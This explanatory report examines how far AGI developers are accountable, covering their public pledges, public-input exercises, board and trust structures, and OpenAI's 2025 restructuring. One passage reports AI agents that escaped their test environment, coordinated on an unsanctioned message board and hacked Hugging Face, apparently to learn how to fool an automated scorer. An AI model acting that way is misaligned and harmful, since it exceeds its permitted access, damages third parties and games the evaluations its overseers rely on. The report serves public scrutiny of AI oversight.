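# Accountability of companies building artificial general intelligence: public input, insiders' freedom to speak and outside oversight

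## What accountability means and what AGI companies have promised

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The best-known companies that intend to build it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Their leaders have said for years that society should help govern the technology. For now, the companies decide what to train, when to release it and how much to tell outsiders.

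The term AGI has no settled meaning. In its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Five years later its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that reasons better than most people but needs constant supervision could meet Altman's definition but not the Charter's. The difference matters because OpenAI promised in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and start helping it, if that rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" and gave no outside body a role in judging when a rival is close enough.

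### Answering questions and facing consequences

A widely used definition of accountability comes from research on the European Union. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

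Answerability is accountability without the consequences. A landlord who replies to every letter about a broken boiler, with reasons, is answerable to the tenant. The landlord becomes accountable once the tenant can take those letters to a tribunal with the power to cut the rent, even if the tribunal never hears the case. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction was enough, because it distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily.

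Scholars dispute this condition, and some would count reporting and debate as sufficient. Bovens disagreed with them but replaced "sanctions" with the broader "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries get results without being able to punish anyone. He also counted damage to a reputation. This broad definition creates a difficulty for judging AI companies. If bad press is a consequence, then any developer that answers journalists' questions is slightly accountable, and the degree of accountability depends on how much the bad press harms it.

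Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, sets a stricter standard for AI systems and the people responsible for them. The paper argues that there is no accountability without a sanction, because understanding what a powerful system did, and why, does not correct the imbalance of power between it and its users. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, take much the same view of AI laboratories. They want companies to record who took each important decision, but concede that such a record provides only answerability, and that the name on it is "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

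Openness alone does not meet Bovens's definition either, since a company can publish a report without giving anyone the job of examining it. Consultation also falls short because it gathers people's views to inform a decision, whereas accountability means that somebody has to justify their actions afterwards. Bovens admitted that this distinction is slight in practice, because people who expect hard questions later tend to adjust their conduct now.

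Kun's oldest example, clause 61 of Magna Carta, shows how specific a working accountability arrangement can be. Under the charter, which constrained the king of England in 1215, the barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. Four of the twenty-five could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, and if he ignored them, the barons had the right to enforce the charter with military force. The clause makes clear who asks the questions, who judges the answers and what happens if the king doesn't comply, so it is a useful standard for assessing what AGI companies have promised.

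### What the companies have said about sharing control

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In the mission statement it filed for 2016 and 2017, it said it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Fortune, 2026).

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a larger claim: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, but this promise gives the beneficiaries no say in the decisions. OpenAI also warned that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

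Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, told a committee of the US Congress that the Charter "governs how we as an organization approach our mission". OpenAI tied itself to the Charter more firmly when it set up OpenAI LP, a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI wrote at the time that the new company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the Charter's aims, that the nonprofit's board controlled it, and that all investors and employees signed agreements to that effect. The forum for holding the company to account was therefore the organisation's own board. OpenAI said it owed its duty to humanity, but it gave humanity no seat on that board and no procedure for complaining.

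Public participation became an explicit theme with OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published on 24 February 2023. He wanted the "governance of AGI to be widely and fairly shared", and he called for "great scrutiny" of every effort to build AGI and "public consultation for major decisions". More concretely, he proposed that companies submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, that there be public standards for when to halt a training run or withdraw a model, and that governments have insight into training runs above a certain size. He was vaguer about who decides, hoping that "the institutions of the world" would eventually agree on broad limits for how people may use AI. The only checks already in force were again internal: the nonprofit's power to override for-profit interests and a cap on what shareholders could earn. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's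 CEO says governments should be aware of AI training*, OpenAI meant to go on publishing only sparingly about its models, a choice that scientists had already criticised and that is hard to reconcile with the call for "great scrutiny".

Three months later, on 22 May 2023, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they discussed systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and wrote that "people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds and defaults" for AI, but admitted that "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". They also outlined an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, modelled on the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear facilities. This is the closest OpenAI's leaders came to Clause 61 in these documents.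 But the authority did not exist, and it would not have covered the questions about AI behaviour on which the public was supposed to vote, such as what an AI may say. Until governments created it, companies could begin adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily.

In the current version, *Our principles*, dated 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) listed "democratization" first among five principles and promised to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few". This requires, he wrote, that "key decisions about AI are made via democratic processes" and "not just made by AI labs". The word "just" implies that the laboratories would keep a share of these decisions, but Altman did not say how large a share. He also did not list the key decisions, name a body to make them or say what OpenAI would do if a democratic process went against it. The text replaces the fiduciary duty to humanity with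 a weaker commitment that OpenAI will be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

Altman made this point more strongly on his personal blog that month, arguing that the democratic process must keep more weight than companies and that OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power. Infobae's *Sam Altman pide democratizar la IA* (2026) carried the post in Spanish.

One objection is that "democratization" here mostly means wide access to a product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that Altman never offered competing providers as the alternative to concentrated power, so OpenAI can remain a central supplier and still describe itself as decentralising. OpenAI's later summaries lend the objection some support. Its public policy agenda (2026), dated 3 June, keeps the sentence about resisting concentrated power but omits the one about democratic processes.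 The agenda is more concrete than the principles about accountability, however. OpenAI backs state laws with whistleblower protections and "enforceable accountability", and it wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to evaluate the most capable models. The center is an identifiable forum, but evaluation by government experts is not the same as people around the world deciding democratically.

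Anthropic and Google DeepMind made comparable statements in September 2026, which Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, a pledge that Altman matched. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work, and Rosenbacke and colleagues record no matching commitment from him. Amodei at least specified which outsiders would get access and what kind, but access alone does not give them authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues judge that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

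Critics see the missing forum as the main problem. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) responds to a recent remark by Altman that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice and that nobody in the US federal government seems willing to stop him. He cites polling in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. The polling shows support for outside control, but not what trade-off between risk and benefit the same people would accept, which was the subject of Altman's remark.

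### Who can see inside, and the case for secrecy

All these promises are hard to fulfil because the forum judging a company needs information about it, and Kun notes that a forum can often get detailed information only with the cooperation of the party it is judging. Outsiders depend on what a developer discloses. Employees see far more, but their contracts may stop them from passing it on, for instance through non-disparagement clauses, which forbid even truthful criticism of the company.

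The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the fullest public example. Hugging Face runs an online repository of AI models and datasets. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the individual steps. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face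 as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day. On 26 August it published a 37-page report, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations.

OpenAI set the limits of that outside analysis. It asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, and it supplied the material, including some 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and reasoned. OpenAI (2026) had written on 21 July that its models broke in to obtain the solutions to a test. Even with those limits, METR and Redwood reached a different conclusion, that the agents could already produce answers when they broke in and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. For the weeks before 7 July, the public relies on OpenAI's own report. Axios' *OpenAI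 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relates that the company described in it several warning signs that it had missed or failed to act on. Forlini noticed that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

Still, a developer has good reasons to keep some things back. Kun grants that disclosure can conflict with safety, privacy and the legal protection of intellectual property. A company that publishes its training methods gives them to competitors for free. A full description of a dangerous capability may help someone reproduce it, and details of a security weakness help the next attacker exploit it. OpenAI sensibly withheld a detail of this last kind when it responded to the July incident. Its first statement mentioned a flaw in another firm's software but did not name the product while OpenAI worked with that firm on a fix. It published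 the name a week later.

But the company usually decides alone when the reasons apply, and it can be wrong. OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make up that early language model, because it could not tell how they would affect society. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing systems step by step. Secrecy can also deprive other defenders of what they need. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, made that point in OpenAI's own announcement of the incident: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret."

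Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting a company withhold the content of a sensitive decision from the public, for a stated reason and period, but never the fact that a record of the decision exists. An independent supervisor would read the whole record. This division would ease much of the dispute. The case for secrecy is fairly strong for model weights, unrepaired flaws and recipes for harm, but much weaker for who approved a test or how often tests have gone wrong.

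That last number is now in dispute. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Cases still under review, or a different way of counting, might explain part of the gap. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address what its models did (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If both figures are accurate, OpenAI disclosed about three times as many incidents to an office with the power to sue as it did to the public.

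## Public consultations: what people were asked and what changed

In February 2023, Altman called for public consultation on major decisions about AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have since sought the public's views through grants, online votes, surveys and an invitation to comment on a draft. Almost all of their questions were about how a chatbot should behave.

### How a public input exercise runs

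Whoever sets the question in a public consultation limits the answers people can give. For example, a person asked to pick the best of four chatbot replies has no way to say that the company should delay the chatbot.

Next, the organiser finds participants. A polling firm can recruit a sample that resembles the population in age, sex and income. A company can also accept comments from anyone, which is cheaper but favours people with spare time, strong opinions or a commercial interest.

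The organiser then combines conflicting views, and the method can change which statement ranks first. Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, lets participants submit short statements and vote on each other's. Its software groups participants with similar voting patterns and can then score each statement by, roughly, multiplying its approval rates in the different groups. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and another 20%. Statement A is approved by 95% of the large group but only 30% of the small one, for 82% overall. Statement B gets 80% and 75%, for 79% overall. Ranking by overall approval puts A first. Multiplying the group rates puts B first, because A scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29, and B scores 0.80 × 0.75, or 0.60.

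Finally, somebody turns the result into a decision. In every exercise described here, the company kept that step for itself.

### Early experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI started with grants on 25 May 2023, three days after its leaders called for democratic decisions on AI's limits. Its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in "setting up a democratic process for deciding what rules AI systems should follow" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). The company said the results would not bind it, at least for the time being.

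OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and a committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the winners. Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, advised the company. According to *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024), the company hoped to avoid the problems that social media companies had faced.

The teams found it difficult to consult the public. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more enthusiastic about how models behave, a bias that favours the developer. Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing its focus groups because speech recognition tools such as OpenAI's Whisper handled Tagalog and other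 local languages poorly.

A team called Collective Dialogues had US participants produce guidelines for AI assistants, including on vaccine information. Every guideline won more than 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. But in each session, a few people thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, and they were outvoted.

OpenAI published the teams' code and formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. In its account of the programme, it did not name any rule for its models that it had changed because of the teams' findings.

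Anthropic went further in its experiment by training a model on what people said. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, which the company did with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit concerned with how the public can govern technology. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. A model compares possible answers against the principles, and the results become training data. In 2023, about 1,000 US adults, chosen to resemble the population, used Polis to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers discarded duplicates and unusable statements, kept those with enough support across the two opinion groups that Polis found, and reworded them for training.

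The public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility, for example for people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. Anthropic had borrowed parts of its list from existing texts such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while participants seem to have come up with most of theirs themselves.

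The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model with the public constitution showed less bias across nine social dimensions, such as disability and physical appearance. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model refused to answer.

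But these were research models. The clearest effect on the product came with Claude 3 in March 2024, when Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Collective Alignment work turned to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people by February 2025, when it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In August it reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

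According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant looked at between five and twenty prompts, ranked four possible replies to each, explained the ranking and scored a set of criteria for a good answer. Participants did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI chose the prompts and based them on twelve of the Spec's principles. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from OpenAI, lists these principles, which include fairness, admitting uncertainty, empathy, erotica and the targeted manipulation of political views. All twelve concern what a model does in a conversation.

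OpenAI's main result was that people agreed with the Spec about 80% of the time. To measure this, OpenAI had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies people had ranked, using its reading of the Spec, and counted how often the two agreed. The figure is not the share of people who approved of the rules, which OpenAI had not asked them to read. OpenAI had also trained the model on data about human preferences, so the model may agree with people because it has learned what they like, whatever the Spec says. OpenAI acknowledged that this training probably influenced how the model read the rules.

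The disagreements are more informative. They clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes to the Spec and tested which drafts brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for instance that participants would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. Neither method included asking participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant.

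OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. The Spec ranks its instructions, with OpenAI's platform-level rules at the top and guidelines at the bottom. OpenAI said it would be less likely to accept a public proposal the higher the rule ranked, so people could most easily change the guidelines, which users can already override. In the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

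OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set others aside "based on principle or feasibility". *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), from the vendor blog OwnYourAI, reproduces the old and new wording of one adopted change, which concerned political persuasion. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows political content written for a broad or unspecified audience, on the same condition, and adds that this holds whichever politician, party or campaign the content is about. The new wording is clearer, but it seems to permit and forbid much the same content as before.

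Many participants made a larger request on the same subject: they wanted political content tailored to the reader. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The refusal was sensible, because someone ranking four replies in one conversation can't judge what would happen if a campaign held ten million conversations.

A new rule also has no effect unless the models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models, using other models as judges, partly to see how well the tested models follow their own makers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% adherence to OpenAI's rules and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. That model predates the changes prompted by the survey, so the result doesn't show whether they worked, but wording alone had evidently not determined how the model handled political content.

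In January 2026, OpenAI released a dataset from the survey containing about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts. Some criteria were pre-written and others were written by participants. The dataset shows what gets lost when a company combines people's views. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted an answer without moral or religious commentary, and another wanted the Islamic context explained. The condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, and none of the four for this prompt mentions religion. Hitzig and colleagues concede that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

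To test the criteria further, 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original survey, judged newly written answers. The scores were a poor guide to individual preferences, with a given person preferring the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were a fair guide to the group's averaged ranking, getting about 75% of comparisons right.

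### What happened to the request for erotica

A large share of the survey's participants wanted ChatGPT to write erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI's summary, OpenAI replied that it already intended to allow this, but that doing so responsibly needed more research and product work. So in August 2025 OpenAI neither adopted nor rejected the suggestion.

In October 2025, Altman announced an "adult mode" that would produce erotica for verified adults. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* reports that it had been due in the first quarter of 2026. Some executives objected, including Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy. OpenAI later dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. The company says her opposition to the feature played no part.

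OpenAI delayed the feature, then confirmed to the *Financial Times* in late March 2026 that it was on hold indefinitely. Staff worried that users would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and that minors would see sexual material, while investors saw considerable risk for little commercial gain. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) adds that OpenAI wanted to research the effects of explicit chats before deciding. Thubron puts more emphasis on OpenAI's shift towards business products, as part of which it also dropped its video app, Sora. Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

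The public's support for allowing erotica was on record throughout, but it does not seem to have determined what OpenAI did. OpenAI was leaning towards allowing it before the survey, and accounts of its later reversal mention staff, investors and strategy but not the people surveyed.

The survey was a poor basis for this decision. OpenAI had warned in August 2025 that participants judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance, both of which staff later raised as concerns. But OpenAI could have explained these risks to the same people and asked them again. Several hundred of them returned for the follow-up study published in January 2026, in which OpenAI asked them to rank more replies.

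### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that builds its own models, opened a six-week comment period on its draft "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" on 14 September 2026. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Among other things, it requires models to accept correction and shutdown and forbids them from helping with weapons of mass destruction.

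Anyone commenting on Microsoft's code can read the rules and criticize them directly, unlike the people in OpenAI's survey. Microsoft also consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public while drafting the code. It plans to revise the code later in 2026 and use it to guide models from 2027. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company has not trained its current models on the code, so people can comment before the rules take effect.

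Microsoft asked, among other things, how to embed values in models, whether an idea such as "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate, and how the code should deal with several AI systems acting together. In a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *Microsoft Unveils Draft AI Code Emphasising Human Control And Shutdown*, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, gave two more examples: whether AI should respect a user's boundaries, and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state.

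One question comes closer to governance. Microsoft asks how AI development can continue to advance while keeping the necessary safety constraints. This touches on pace, but the wording assumes that development will continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to a larger gap in the draft, which includes an instruction for the model not to resist a shutdown but does not specify who controls the switch or who decides to use it.

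Microsoft's comment period resembles government rule-making, but no one can take the company to court for ignoring a good objection, though it has promised to review the feedback it receives. When a US federal agency ignores a significant comment on a proposed rule, an affected party can ask a court to strike the rule down.

### How much power the participants had

Planners faced this problem long before AI companies did. In 1969, Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US federal programmes for poor city neighbourhoods, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. She had seen officials invite residents to meetings and then do what they had already planned. She wrote that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

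Her ladder has eight rungs. On the two lowest, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win residents over or to cure them of their supposed faults. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she grouped as tokenism. Under placation, residents may advise and sometimes have influence, but officials keep the right to judge whether the advice is legitimate or feasible. Residents have real power only from the sixth rung up. Under partnership they share decisions by agreed rules that officials cannot change alone, under delegated power they have the dominant say, and under citizen control they run the programme.

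OpenAI's grants belong on the fourth rung, consultation. The teams designed serious processes, but nobody had undertaken to act on what their participants decided.

Collective Constitutional AI is harder to classify. The votes supplied the constitution for the research model, which comes close to partnership, although Anthropic and its collaborators wrote the procedure and could have changed it. For Claude, the same exercise was a consultation from which Anthropic adopted one principle.

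OpenAI's 2025 survey falls between what Arnstein called consultation and placation. Arnstein listed attitude surveys as a typical form of consultation. But OpenAI also turned the answers into proposals, accepted a few and set others aside on grounds of "principle or feasibility", which is almost the same wording Arnstein used for the right that officials keep under placation.

Microsoft's comment period is consultation, at least until the revised code shows what the company did with the comments.

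Arnstein knew that the ladder was a simplification. It measures participants' power but largely ignores whether they were representative or well informed, so a badly run referendum would rank above a careful citizens' assembly that only advises. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* (2024), by Ovadya, Thorburn and colleagues, addresses this problem. OpenAI had thanked its lead author for his help with the grants. The paper describes stages by which an organisation can hand over decisions in a particular area. At first, the existing authority decides alone. A democratic process then informs the authority's decisions, later makes binding decisions itself, and finally also controls which questions come up and how. Process quality is assessed separately.

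By this measure, the companies have improved the quality of their consultations more than they have moved up the levels. Ovadya and colleagues still called Anthropic's experiment a promising direction.

### Values, but not pace, release or ownership

The main objection to these exercises is that they ask the public how a chatbot should behave while the company alone decides the important matters of how fast to develop AI, what to release and who owns it. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* raised a version of this concern about the grant programme.

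The complaint about scope is largely correct. The grants were for rules that AI systems should follow, Anthropic's participants wrote principles for a chatbot, and OpenAI's survey took its prompts from twelve rules about conversations. No frontier developer appears to have asked the general public in 2026 when to halt a training run, whether to release a model or who should control the company. Microsoft's question about advancing within safety constraints came closest. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists government and union partnerships, lobbying, memberships and political action committees, but not public consultation, as the ways the company advances its policy priorities.

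The accusation that the work was all for show is weaker, because OpenAI published the data, the proposals it refused and a list of the survey's flaws. A company that only wanted good publicity would hardly have done that. OpenAI also warned that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". The work reads like honest research into public opinion, but the problem is that OpenAI also presents it as a form of control. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it is investing in such mechanisms to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped.

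Defenders can answer that these are early trials. OpenAI called its survey "an early-stage experiment", and the grant teams found problems that nobody should ignore before making a result binding. If opinions change within days and the sample leans towards people who like AI, a binding vote could be worse than none. This was a good argument in 2024, but it gets weaker with each exercise that improves the method without limiting the company's discretion. OpenAI has given no date or condition for handing over even a minor decision.

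The other defence, that experts must decide technical matters, is right for questions a survey cannot settle, such as whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. But how much risk to accept for faster progress is not a technical question, even though it depends on technical facts, and ordinary people can learn those facts. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners over several weekends before recommending in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

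A developer could do something similar on a small scale by asking a representative group, advised by experts, which warning signs should stop a training run, and committing in advance to adopt the answer or explain publicly why not. People who can read the test results would still decide whether to stop a particular run. In one of OpenAI's grant projects, participants trusted a process in which experts edited the clauses and people took the final vote.

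## Boards, foundations and trusts that can overrule management

The company kept the final decision in every consultation described above. Within a company, that decision ultimately belongs to the board of directors, which can hire and dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders normally elect the board, but OpenAI has given most of that power to a nonprofit, and Anthropic has given most of it to a trust. Both bodies are supposed to put the public ahead of investors. DeepMind's founders wanted a similar arrangement but did not get one.

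### Who appoints, who dismisses and who can sue

A company's legal form determines whom its directors must serve. In an ordinary US company, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if the directors breach those duties. A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, and its directors must pursue its charitable purpose. The state's attorney general can take them to court on behalf of the people the nonprofit is meant to benefit. Those people are "all of humanity" in the case of OpenAI's nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

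A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But in Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders can sue the directors for getting that balance wrong. Those who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less.

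| | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive | What directors must serve | Who can enforce this in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's board picked its own members | The nonprofit's board | The mission | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | The nonprofit's board appoints the company's board | The company's board | The mission alone on safety and security; otherwise a balance with shareholders' returns | The attorneys general, through the nonprofit; shareholders |
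| Anthropic, under its listing plans | A trust elects the majority, shareholders the rest | The board | A balance of public purpose, shareholders' returns and people affected | Shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Google's parent company, Alphabet | Google and Alphabet | Alphabet and its shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders |

### November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, and from then on the nonprofit's board ran the whole enterprise. Altman presented this structure as a safeguard in his May 2023 testimony to the US Senate, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes at length. He said that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit arm, that most directors were independent and held no equity, and that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. A month later, he said at a Bloomberg technology conference, "The board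 can fire me. I think that's important."

OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board had three members from the company (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (the technology executives Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley and the policy researcher Helen Toner). Sutskever and the outsiders voted Altman out and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples.

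Within days, the *New York Times* reported that Altman had rebuked Toner in October over a paper she had co-written at Georgetown University. The paper criticised how OpenAI released ChatGPT and described Anthropic more favourably. Altman told colleagues that criticism from a director carried weight and could hurt the company while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to the newspaper, senior figures at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board.

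Altman had a reasonable business concern, since investigators read what directors publish. But Toner's legal duty was to the mission, and a director can hardly supervise a chief executive who can have her removed for criticising the company.

The paper was probably not the main cause of Altman's dismissal. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board was already discussing removing him when the row over it began. By her account, directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and after the paper appeared he lied to other directors to push her out. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal.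 OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

The board's decision lasted less than a week. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned, and Sutskever himself signed their letter. Many admired Altman, and many also stood to profit from a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. His departure put that sale at risk. On 21 November OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, under which Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

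The directors gave in because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value to Microsoft. No court or regulator had overruled the directors, and their legal right to dismiss Altman was never in doubt.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

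More than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, 23 April 2025). Under the name Not For Private Gain, they argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only a means to it. They wrote that no amount of money would serve that purpose better than control of a leading AI company. They also pointed out that elected officials would lose the power to enforce that purpose. Only shareholders could then sue over how the company balanced profit against the public interest, and shareholders have a strong reason to prefer profit.

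OpenAI replied to Goldman that the change would strengthen the nonprofit, which would grow with the business. The two sides disagreed about whether money or control matters more to a charity with this mission.

The attorneys general had strong leverage. Goldman noted that OpenAI needed their approval and had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. In early May 2025, after what the Delaware Department of Justice called "engagement and prompting" from the two offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI continued to defend the revised plan, telling California in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions".

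OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation's control comes from a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), those shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or let anyone else vote in the election of directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.

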